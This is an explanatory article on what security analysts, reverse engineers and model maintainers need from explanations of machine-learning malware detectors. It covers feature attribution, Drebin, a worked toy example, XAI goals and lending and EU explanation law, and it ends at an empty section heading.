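# What Security Analysts Need from Explanations of Machine-Learning Malware Detectors

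## What does a malware detector give an analyst, and what counts as an explanation?

A malware detector is software that examines a file or program and labels it malicious or benign. Traditional detectors look for signatures, which are byte patterns that experts have extracted from known malware. To build a machine-learning detector, developers collect many files with known labels and run a training procedure that finds the properties that tend to go with the malicious ones. Such a detector can flag a file nobody has seen before, which matters because there is so much new malware. Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Malware Detection*, cite an AV-Test Institute count of more than 360,000 new samples a day.

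A malware detector outputs a verdict and a score. For most current models, neither shows which properties of the file produced the verdict. Researchers in explainable AI try to supply those reasons, but how useful they are depends on who handles the verdicts and what they have to decide.

### From file to alert

Suppose an employee downloads a Windows program. The file follows the Portable Executable format, with headers containing the metadata Windows needs to load it, a table of where its contents are, and sections that hold compiled code and other content. Antivirus vendors keep their internals secret, so outsiders can only infer how their products check the file. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout that researchers commonly assume, in which the checks are ordered from the least computation to the most.

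Signature matching comes first and takes hundredths of a second. If no signature matches, a machine-learning model takes a fraction of a second to score the file on its static features, which are those a tool can extract without running the program. The designers set two cut-offs for this score. Files below the lower cut-off pass as benign, files above the upper one are classed as malware, and files in between go to dynamic analysis. In that stage, a sandbox (an isolated, instrumented machine) runs the program for several seconds or longer and records its behaviour, and a second model scores the recording. Human experts also examine some files by hand, whatever the automated verdict.

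Static features come from three levels. The lowest is raw bytes and statistics about them, the next is metadata such as header fields and the list of functions the program imports, and the highest is the code itself, after a disassembler has turned it back into readable instructions. An Android app also has a manifest, a file that must declare the permissions the app requests, such as permission to send text messages. Dynamic features are the program's calls to the operating system, its changes to files and its network traffic. Neither kind of feature gives a complete picture, because malware authors compress or scramble their code to defeat static analysis, and some malware detects a sandbox and does nothing malicious until it runs outside one.

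Whichever view the developers choose, software converts the file into a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), one for each feature, and the classifier turns the list into a score. Someone must then choose the threshold above which a score raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign files. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 30 Windows detectors, follows a common convention and sets the threshold, wherever a model allows it, so that 1% of benign files trigger a false alarm.

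Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce far more wrong alerts than correct ones, because almost every file is benign. If 100 files in a million are malicious, a detector that catches 94% of malware at that rate raises 94 correct alerts and 9,999 wrong ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred points to malware. The imbalance can be worse in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports a measurement from one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. That figure comes from a single site and covers alerts of every kind, including malware, but it gives an idea of the mix of alerts that a malware detector adds to.

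### Who reads the alert

Most alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's computers and network. Software on individual machines and on the network generates the alerts, and a central system collects them in a queue. The most basic malware alert contains only a file name, a machine, a verdict and a score.

Security operations centres (SOCs) usually sort their analysts into three tiers. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Hype to ROI* that no formal standard prescribes this scheme, though it is common among practitioners and vendors and in job advertisements. In their working definitions, a tier-1 analyst has up to two years' experience and follows documented playbooks, a tier-2 analyst has three to five years and uses judgement across several systems, and a tier-3 analyst has six or more years and deep technical expertise.

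Tier-1 analysts do triage, which means making a quick first decision about whether an alert deserves investigation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes this work, based on about fourteen months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university. The analysts there, most of them students, reviewed an alert, gathered evidence from logs and security tools, decided whether the activity was benign or needed escalation, and wrote up the result in a ticket. Formal procedure covered only part of this work. They also had to know the university's systems, users and recurring alerts, and a file's features include none of that knowledge. Researchers are now trying to automate the same decision. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares five designs of language-model agent that start from one alert, search the logs, and then close or escalate it.

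An escalated alert goes to tier 2. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes the tier 2 analyst as an incident responder, who investigates the alert, connects it with other events and tries to establish who is behind it. The responder must determine how far an attack has spread and decide what to do about it, for instance whether to cut a machine off the network. Tier 3 analysts look for intruders that no alert has caught, do forensic work and refine the detection rules.

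Reverse engineers and other malware analysts, who may work in a SOC, at an antivirus company or as consultants, often already know or strongly suspect that a file is malicious and want to find out what it does. Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 of them at 18 companies. Only one mainly aimed to add files and addresses to a block list, the task closest to the detector's own verdict. Eight mainly aimed to extract the malicious behaviour, seven to track the attackers' tactics and techniques, and the others to sort samples into families or write reports for clients. Botacin (2024), in *What do malware analysts want from academia?*, surveyed another 21 professionals and found that they still do a significant part of their work manually.

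The last reader is the model maintainer, who trains the detector, watches its error rates and decides when to retrain it, move the threshold or remove a feature. Maintainers seldom care about one particular file. These decisions are needed because malware changes after a model is trained. *EXE-Bench* compared 30 models, and the winner was a set of decision trees built on features that experts had designed by hand. The benchmark's measure, the F1 score, combines the share of malware caught with the share of alerts that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Trained on files from 2017 or earlier, the winner scored 0.99 on test files from the same collection. Its average on files dated between 2019 and 2022 was 0.78, the best of the 30 models.

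### What an explanation is

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition that fits most of the technical literature. For an input x = (x₁, …, x_d) and a model's prediction f(x) = y, an explanation is a list of the same length, r = (r₁, …, r_d), in which rᵢ is the relevance of feature i to that prediction. A positive value counts towards the predicted label and a negative value against it. This is called a feature attribution, and analysts usually see it as a ranked list or coloured highlights.

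This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of "explanation". Here, r is meant to explain why the model labelled the file malicious, not why the file *is* malicious or what it would do to a network. Any d numbers fit the required format, even if they are wrong, so an explanation also needs fidelity, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed.

In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners and showed them four kinds of explanation for a flagged file: highlighted features, a confidence figure such as 90%, a few known malware files that resemble it, and the file's own history in earlier attacks. Only the highlighted features are a relevance vector. Another possible format is a counterfactual explanation, which names a small change to the file that would flip the verdict.

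The field distinguishes *local* explanations, which cover one verdict on one file, from *global* explanations, which cover the model's behaviour over all files. A tier-1 analyst handling an alert needs a local explanation. A maintainer who suspects that a detector has learned a spurious pattern needs a global explanation, or many local ones.

The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. Some models are readable by design, such as a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree, or a weighted sum whose weights anyone can look up. For the rest, researchers use a separate method to compute a *post-hoc* explanation after training. Some post-hoc methods only need to submit inputs and observe outputs. They alter the file's features many times, record how the score changes, and fit a simple surrogate model to the results. Others work directly from the network's internal parameters.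 A readable model is its own explanation, whereas a surrogate is an approximation whose fidelity is uncertain in each case. However, Manthena, Shajarian and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* that even a transparent model may need post-hoc help once it grows complex.

### Drebin, and a small invented detector

The historical model for the ranked list is Drebin, an Android malware detector that Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) designed to run on the phone itself. It extracts eight sets of static features. Four come from the manifest: the hardware the app requests, the permissions it requests, the names of its components, and the system events it listens for. The other four come from the code: API calls that require a permission, the permissions the app uses, API calls common in malware, and network addresses. The whole dataset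 yielded roughly 545,000 distinct features. Drebin represents each app as a list with a one for every feature it has and a zero for every feature it lacks.

Drebin's classifier is a linear support vector machine, which gives each feature a fixed weight. To score an app, Drebin adds up the weights of the features present and compares the sum with a threshold. Explaining the decision then takes almost no extra computation. Drebin keeps the k largest weights that pushed the app towards a malicious verdict and fits each into a sentence template, so that the camera feature becomes "App uses hardware feature camera." It shows these sentences with a confidence score for the decision. The explanation involves no approximation because the relevance values are the classifier's own weights, as *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) observes.

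Drebin caught 94% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1% when tested on 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, nearly all from 2010 to 2012. An app counted as malicious if at least two of ten antivirus scanners had flagged it. Arp and colleagues checked the explanations by comparing the top features of four malware families with what was already known about them. For FakeInstaller, which secretly sends text messages to expensive premium numbers, the top two were a call for sending messages (weight 1.12) and the SEND_SMS permission (0.84). The match is encouraging, but the same features also led to false alarms, most of which were benign apps that sent messages and handled sensitive data. Arp and colleagues expected the explanation to help in these cases by letting the reader judge whether the app's behavior was justified. They intended the explanations primarily for the phone's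 owner and secondarily for researchers.

Drebin's apps are old, but *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) extracted the same features from newer apps and found that the features were still competitive, though weaker than models based on calls to the operating system.

The following miniature of Drebin shows how such an explanation works. The detector and its weights are invented. It has five features and a bias, a constant that it adds to every app's score.

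| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| SEND_SMS permission (may send text messages) | +1.2 |
| READ_PHONE_STATE permission (may read details of the phone and its network) | +0.7 |
| Advertising library (ready-made code for showing adverts) | +0.6 |
| Hard-coded server address (written into the app's code) | +0.5 |
| Launcher icon (the app is visible on the home screen) | −0.4 |
| Bias | −1.5 |

Take an app with all five features. Its score is

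−1.5 + 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.1.

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), converts any score to a prediction confidence between 0 and 1. The app's score of 1.1 becomes 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.5 (a score of zero), so the detector flags the app. An app with none of the five features would have a score of −1.5, which is the bias alone, and a prediction confidence of 0.18.

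The relevance of each feature is its weight multiplied by its value in this app, rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ. The analyst would see something like this:

**Verdict: malicious (0.75)**

1. App may send text messages: +1.2
2. App may read phone details: +0.7
3. App contains an advertising library: +0.6
4. App contacts a fixed server address: +0.5
5. App shows a launcher icon: −0.4

Every xᵢ is 1 here, so the local explanation has the same numbers as the global one, the table of weights. The two differ when a feature is missing. In an app without the advertising library, that feature's weight in the model is still +0.6, but its relevance is 0. The score falls to 0.5 and the prediction confidence to 0.62, but the app is still flagged.

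The list also omits the bias, which belongs to no feature. The five listed numbers add up to 2.6, but the bias of −1.5 brings the score down to 1.1. A Drebin-style display, which keeps only the largest weights on the malicious side, would omit the launcher icon too. The analyst would then see four reasons for suspicion, but not the −1.9 points that the bias and the icon together contribute to the score.

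Even with the full list, each reader has more work to do. A triager has to find out whether this app has a legitimate reason to send text messages, which depends on what the app is for. A reverse engineer will probably start with line 4, even though the detector gives it the smallest positive weight, because they can look up the server address and perhaps block it. The maintainer should look closely at line 3. Many harmless apps show adverts, so the weight of +0.6 on the library that displays them may reflect how the training data was collected.

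## Which goals can an explanation serve, and which are said to matter for malware?

The triager, the reverse engineer and the maintainer each want something different from the ranked list for the invented Android app. Researchers in explainable AI call these purposes goals. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) reviewed about 400 works from many fields and found almost no agreement on what an explainable model should achieve, so they sorted the stated purposes into nine goals and named the main audience for each. A survey of malware detection later adopted their list of goals.

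### Nine goals and their audiences

| Goal | What the explanation should help with | Main audience | Works cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Judging whether the model will act as intended | Domain experts; users affected by its decisions | 9 |
| Causality | Finding relationships in the data that may be causal | Domain experts; managers and executives; regulators | 7 |
| Transferability | Learning the model's limits, so as to reuse or improve it | Domain experts; data scientists | 50 |
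| Informativeness | Supporting a decision with information about the problem | Everyone | 111 |
| Confidence | Checking that the model is robust and stable | Domain experts; developers; managers; regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | Revealing bias in the data or the results | Users affected by decisions; regulators | 14 |
| Accessibility | Letting non-experts understand the model and help improve it | Product owners; managers; users affected by decisions | 31 |
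| Interactivity | Letting users adjust the model and interact with it | Domain experts; users affected by decisions | 8 |
| Privacy awareness | Checking whether the model has captured private data | Users affected by decisions; regulators | 1 |

Domain experts are people who know the model's field, such as doctors or malware analysts. The last column counts the works cited for each goal, and many works appear in several rows. These counts reflect the purposes researchers state, which may differ from what readers need. Informativeness has the highest count partly because it is a broad category that includes most work on extracting readable rules from a model. Trustworthiness has only nine works, even though Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that several authors consider it the main aim of explainable AI.

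Most of the list predates this work: Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had named five aims, which were trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. He argued that people ask for explanations when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. In one of his examples, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. These patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low.

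*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) has a longer list of properties that explanations can help people check, including reliability, robustness, privacy and usability. These resemble the later goals of confidence, privacy awareness and accessibility. Another goal, interactivity, came partly from research on autonomous agents.

### The ranking for malware

Shokouhinejad and colleagues restate the nine goals in one line each and then rank them. They write that the primary goals for malware detection are trustworthiness, causality, informativeness and confidence, while goals like fairness and privacy awareness matter more in human-centred or privacy-sensitive applications. They justify the ranking in one sentence, arguing that the four goals ensure that people can trust and deploy detectors and use them reliably in security-critical settings. They cite no source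 for the ranking, and no study of analysts supports it.

The audience column may explain the choice of the four primary goals. Malware analysts are domain experts, and the column lists domain experts for all four goals but not for fairness, accessibility or privacy awareness. However, it also lists them for transferability and interactivity, and Shokouhinejad and colleagues do not explain why they leave those two out. Their stated reason also fits managers and model maintainers, who decide whether to deploy a detector, better than it fits tier-1 analysts, who work with whatever detector the organisation already has.

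Other security researchers have chosen different goals. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) put interpretability, trustworthiness and usability first. Manthena and colleagues, writing specifically about malware, give reliability, fairness and error analysis as the reasons to explain a detection, so even the low ranking of fairness is open to dispute.

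Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in another *SoK*, start instead with the people who use explanations: model users, model designers and adversaries. They sort the literature by what these people do with an explanation: make a decision, check the model, check the explanation itself, or attack. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not list attackers in their audience column, although they warn elsewhere that explanations can help people fool a model. Of the studies that Nadeem and colleagues classified, 58% aimed to assist users. Only 14% of the literature they reviewed tested explanations on people, with a median of eight participants, so the missing analyst study is typical of the field.

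Outside security, *Position* (2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, each of whom described a recent project that used an explanation method. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 wanted to enhance trust, 18 wanted to debug a model, and three mentioned regulatory compliance. These answers mildly support trust and informativeness as priorities, but the respondents had chosen to work with explanation methods and were not necessarily the people who had to act on the results. Debugging, which is the maintainer's concern, does not have its own row among the nine goals.

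### Four questions about one alert

A single alert makes the four primary goals easier to tell apart. Suppose the invented detector has flagged the Android app with a prediction confidence of 0.75, and the permission to send text messages tops the list.

Trustworthiness is the goal of showing whether the detector will act as intended once deployed. An analyst needs to know whether the detector is right about apps like the one under review, and overall accuracy does not show this. Lipton notes that if trust only meant expecting good performance, measuring accuracy would be enough and explanations would be unnecessary. People also care about which cases a model gets right. If the detector regularly flags legitimate messaging apps, the analyst should give an alert about a messaging app less weight, however well the detector does on average.

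According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), philosophers and psychologists agree that trust is one party's attitude towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of that other party. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) observes that people often trust untrustworthy models. The malware survey confuses the two by defining trustworthiness as "confidence in the model's predictions and behavior when deployed", which is an attitude. "Confidence" is also the name of another goal on the survey's list. In the wider field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) finds that some authors treat trustworthiness as a goal of explanation, while others treat explanation as one component of trustworthiness.

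The distinction matters because an explanation can raise trust in a bad detector. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from many fields and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and its users' trust, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Even a much larger correlation would not show that explanations help, because most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict would also score well. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), which tested explanation styles on simulated security tasks, recommends designing for calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with the system's reliability. A good explanation of a false alarm should make the verdict less convincing to the triager.

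Causal insight is the goal of learning about causes, either in the model (what made the detector flag this app) or in the malware (what in this app would do harm). An analyst can learn only the first kind of cause from the invented detector's weights, which show that removing the permission to send texts lowers the score by 1.2. Shokouhinejad and colleagues define causality as cause and effect between data variables, but when they describe explanations of single verdicts, they mean causal links between a model's input and its output.

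Another causal question for an incident responder is how the malware got onto the machine. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) stresses that defenders need the answer to block re-entry and create patches. Attribution over the app's features cannot answer this question, because none of the features records how the app arrived. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis* (Milani Fard, 2026) finds a similar gap in platforms such as VirusTotal, a service that collects scan results for submitted files. These platforms provide labels, behavioural traces and metadata, but no coherent account of how the malware's execution unfolds and why each behaviour matters.

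An explanation is informative if it gives the reader what a decision requires. An analyst with this goal asks, "What do I need to know to close or escalate this alert?" Lipton compares a bare prediction to the advice of a supervisor who, when a student asks where to submit a paper, only names a conference. The advice may be right, but the student cannot combine it with what they already know. He adds that an explanation can be informative without revealing how the model works, for example by pointing to similar past cases. Shokouhinejad and colleagues define informativeness more narrowly, as "insights into how decisions are made internally". By that standard, the full list of weights is as informative as an explanation can be, even though it doesn't tell the triager whether the app is meant to send texts.

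Confidence, as a goal, means showing that the detector is reliable and stable. The analyst could ask, "Would I get the same verdict, for the same reasons, on a nearly identical file?" This goal differs from the prediction confidence of 0.75, which is a number the detector attaches to one verdict. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues discuss such output scores separately. With the invented detector, removing any one feature other than the permission to send texts leaves the prediction confidence above 0.5, and the verdict stays malicious. Removing that permission lowers the score from 1.1 to −0.1 and the prediction confidence to 0.48, so the verdict becomes benign. The verdict therefore depends on one feature, which the figure of 0.75 does not reveal. How much this matters depends on the malware, since a developer cannot easily remove the permission from an app built to send premium-rate texts.

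*EGAMA-RC* (2026), a proposed system for triaging malware from the contents of a computer's memory, treats an unstable explanation as a warning sign. It handles a file differently if the prediction rests on unstable or inconsistent evidence, even when the detector's score is high.

### The goals left out

Transferability is the strangest omission, given how quickly malware changes. Lipton also discusses machine learning for security under this goal, where opponents may be actively trying to make the model fail. The disagreement is partly about names, because the malware survey's definition of trustworthiness already includes behaviour after deployment and so covers the drop in accuracy that detectors suffer on newer files. The definition does not include the maintainer's next step of learning from an explanation how to adapt the model.

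Interactivity arguably deserves a higher place, at least for some analysts. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* concludes that experienced analysts benefit from explanations they can manipulate, such as counterfactuals, although its participant pool was small. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study in which 45 SOC analysts sent a language model 3,090 queries over ten months, mainly to understand low-level data and improve their writing, but still made the decisions themselves. This suggests that analysts like to ask follow-up questions, though they averaged only about seven queries each per month, and the queries were not specifically about a malware detector's verdicts.

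Interactivity's low ranking may also affect which methods researchers recommend. Ndichu and colleagues consider counterfactuals particularly suitable for SOCs because analysts can use them to decide what to investigate next. Shokouhinejad and colleagues compare explainers for graph-based models and mark all eight counterfactual methods as "not recommended" for malware, because they see the task as finding the part of the program that best represents the decision.

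Accessibility matters even for technically skilled malware analysts, because an expert in malware is often a novice in machine learning. Nadeem and colleagues find that the people who use security models usually lack the expertise of those who design them. Accessibility should probably be a minimum requirement for all four primary goals rather than a competing goal, because an analyst who cannot understand an explanation gets none of its intended benefits. The obstacles that Ndichu and colleagues describe as most persistent are largely problems of accessibility: explanations that do not fit into analysts' tools, do not correspond to the concepts they work with, or slow down a live investigation. Even simple displays can take time to learn. Nadeem and colleagues cite a tool that only plotted errors and listed the most anomalous items, and analysts could need a full day to get used to it.

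## Why do trust goals differ from those in lending, medicine and other fields?

Shokouhinejad and colleagues rank fairness and privacy awareness lower for malware than for more human-centred fields, of which lending and medicine are the usual examples. A bank's model refuses someone a loan and a hospital's model suggests a patient's diagnosis, whereas a malware detector flags a file. This difference explains most of the ranking, but the ranking's weak point is that malware detection also involves people, since someone wrote the flagged file and someone else was probably using it.

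### A loan, a diagnosis and a file

| | Refused loan | Medical diagnosis | Flagged file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model judges | A person's finances | A patient's health | A file or program |
| Who receives the explanation | The applicant | Usually the clinician, sometimes the patient | The analyst or model maintainer |
| Who can demand it | The applicant, by law | The patient, mostly through the clinician's duty to inform | Usually nobody |
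| Cost of a false alarm | A reliable borrower goes without credit | Needless worry, tests or treatment | Lost analyst time, blocked software, lost sales for its developer |
| Cost of a miss | The lender loses money | The disease goes untreated | An intruder gets in |
| Who tries to defeat the model | A minority of applicants, through fraud | Hardly anyone | The authors of the malware |

Fairness ranks low for malware detectors mainly because they judge files rather than people. Researchers who study fairness in lending compare outcomes between groups of people, such as men and women, and a file belongs to no such group. Privacy also ranks low because most features of a program, such as its header fields and imported functions, reveal nothing about anyone, whereas a loan application consists of personal data.

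Trustworthiness and informativeness rank high in malware detection because the analyst who receives the explanation still has a decision to make. The detector's verdict is only one input to that decision, so the analyst must judge whether to believe the model. A loan applicant reads the reasons for a refusal after the lender has decided, and can dispute the decision or apply again later without making that judgment. A clinician with a suggested diagnosis is in much the same position as the analyst, so in this respect medicine is closer to malware detection than to lending.

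Sometimes patients receive the explanation directly. *Position: the explainability paradox* (Li and Gadyatskaya, 2024) describes an experiment on decision support for people managing their own diabetes, which compared explanations based on rules with explanations based on similar examples. The rules seemed to improve people's understanding of the system slightly. However, both kinds of explanation persuaded people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their performance. A triager who closes alerts because the detector's explanation is convincing also risks accepting wrong verdicts.

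Who is harmed by an error also affects who needs a legal right to reasons. In lending, a wrong refusal hurts the applicant and a wrong approval mostly hurts the lender, so their interests conflict and the lender has little incentive to explain itself. An analyst and the employer who runs the detector have the same interests, and their problem is the time that false alarms take. Practitioners told Mink and colleagues that customers abandon a tool with too many false alarms, but said they would not discard one for its misses, partly because other tools might catch what it missed.

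Confidence, in the sense of stability, matters more in malware detection because malware authors deliberately produce near-identical variants and keep the ones that get through. Lenders also want similar applicants to get similar results, but the small differences between applicants arise by chance. Lending law rests on the usual argument for openness towards the person affected by a decision, and that argument is reversed when the person is a malware author.

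### Who can demand reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient. A malware alert that contains only a verdict and a score would not meet this standard.

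Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* draws on the Act's legislative history to give two purposes for requiring lenders to explain adverse decisions. Lenders who must give reasons are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who receive them learn where their credit falls short. The notice therefore serves both fairness and informativeness.

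The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually scored. The lender may not omit a principal factor, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant, as with the age of a car. In the terms used for malware detectors, this is a requirement for fidelity. However, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

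One method the commentary accepts for selecting reasons is close to a feature attribution. The lender calculates the average points all applicants earned on each factor, then reports the factors on which this applicant fell furthest below the average. The same calculation works for the invented Android detector, with the sign reversed because a high score there is bad. If x̄ᵢ is the share of all apps that have feature i, the excess for the flagged app is wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ). The shares below are also invented.

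| Feature | Share of all apps | Points in this app | Average points | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May send text messages | 10% | +1.2 | +0.12 | +1.08 |
| May read phone details | 60% | +0.7 | +0.42 | +0.28 |
| Fixed server address | 50% | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Advertising library | 80% | +0.6 | +0.48 | +0.12 |
| Launcher icon | 90% | −0.4 | −0.36 | −0.04 |

The advertising library falls from third place to fourth because most apps have one. A notice like those lenders send would list this app's top three or four features without their weights. The applicant would learn which factors mattered most, but not how much each one counted.

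The commentary also covers lenders who combine a scoring model with human judgement. If the applicant fails at one stage, the reasons given must come from that stage. No law imposes this on antivirus products, but analysts would benefit from the same rule. A file can trigger a signature, the static model or the sandbox model, and a model's relevance list can explain an alert only if that model raised it.

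The notice duty remains in force because Regulation B itself requires specific and accurate reasons, although the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on how the duty applies to AI. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB had warned lenders using AI or complex credit models not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons were inaccurate or unspecific. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew this circular and a 2022 one on complex algorithms on May 12, 2025. NCLC, a consumer-law publisher, points out that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents in the same notice and did not question the content of any of them there.

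US fair-lending law has changed more. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that amendments in force since July 21, 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could break the rule through a practice that had a discriminatory effect, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. Fair-housing groups and others are challenging the change in court, where written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) adds that lenders can still be liable for discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, which covers many home loans, and under some state laws. For credit cards and most car loans, lenders now face less federal pressure to find out why their results differ between groups. So fairness requirements can change even in lending, the standard example of a field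 that has them.

In the European Union, the main provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions that the law authorises and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

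The word "explanation" appears in Recital 71, not in Article 22. The recital helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no right by itself. Article 15 gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit assessment, the EU's Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. If a company objects that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

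Quarantining a file usually falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR because it is not a decision about a person. Automatically locking an employee's account because of unusual behaviour is much closer to such a decision. Recital 71, however, lists the security and reliability of a service among the purposes for which legislators may authorise automated decisions.

Article 22 may change. On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* then reported that an early compromise draft among the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*,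 2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the EU institutions were still to come. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks finish.

The EU's AI Act goes further and creates an explicit right to an explanation. Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system must be listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes models that assess creditworthiness. Most diagnostic software is not listed there, because the Act treats it as high-risk through separate rules on medical devices. Patients who want an explanation will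 therefore mostly have to rely on other laws.

Malware detectors are not on the list either. The nearest entry covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, but under Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components. Article 86 excludes that entry in any case. Similarly, the Act's entry on creditworthiness leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud. Attackers and fraudsters would be among the most interested readers of these systems' explanations.

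Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that member-state representatives confirmed a compromise on May 13, 2026 that amends the EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems and the dates on which parts of the Act take effect. Under the compromise, people affected by a malware detector's decision still cannot routinely demand reasons for it.

The EU's Digital Services Act is the law that comes closest to requiring an explanation for a malware verdict. Article 17 requires hosting services, including app stores, to give a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict something as illegal or as a breach of their terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision and, where relevant, the use of automated means. A developer whose app is removed from a store after a false malware verdict can therefore expect reasons from the store, but has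 no such claim on an antivirus company whose product blocks the program on customers' machines.

### Advice for an applicant and advice for an attacker

Explaining why a loan was refused can help both the applicant and the lender. If an applicant learns that existing debts were the problem and pays some of them off, their score rises and the lender faces less risk. Both benefit only if the factor is really connected to repayment. An applicant who buys a newer car because the notice mentioned the age of the old one might get a better score without becoming a safer borrower.

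The second case is the main concern in malware detection. A malware author wants to make the change identified by a counterfactual explanation while keeping the program's harmful behaviour. Whether this is possible depends on the feature. An app that runs a premium-rate texting scam needs permission to send texts, but it can work without its advertising library, which has nothing to do with the fraud. Explaining a detector's decisions therefore helps attackers less if the detector relies on features essential to the malicious behaviour than if it relies on artifacts, which are easier to change.

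Li and Gadyatskaya cite experiments showing that attackers can exploit explanations in practice. In one, Kuppa and Le-Khac used counterfactual explanations to undermine both the robustness and the confidentiality of security classifiers. They tested evasion with a dataset of 30,120 malware samples. Other researchers used explanations to choose changes that significantly reduced the performance of malware classifiers. Li and Gadyatskaya conclude that defences against attackers who exploit explanations are far less developed than defences against those who exploit only predictions.

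Withholding explanations gives limited protection, though. Anyone who can query a detector freely and see its scores can compute some post-hoc explanations without the vendor's help. The vendor can make this harder by limiting queries or by showing only the verdict and hiding the score. Withholding explanations makes the most sense when the vendor also restricts access in these ways.

How much detail an explanation can safely give also depends on who can see it. An analyst in a security operations centre can study a full relevance list that outsiders never see, but a public scanning site or phone app shows the same list to everyone. Drebin shows its explanations to the phone's owner, who could be a malware author. For this kind of product, a general description like "may send texts to premium numbers" is safer than a ranked list with weights, and the owner probably finds it easier to use.

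Practitioners do not seem especially worried about attackers who target the model. Only four of the 18 interviewed by Mink and colleagues named robustness to attack as an important factor when choosing a tool. They may have found that attackers have easier options, since several thought rule-based tools were easier to evade. The interviews do not show that publishing explanations would be harmless, because the attackers these practitioners had faced did not have them.

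### What an explanation gives away

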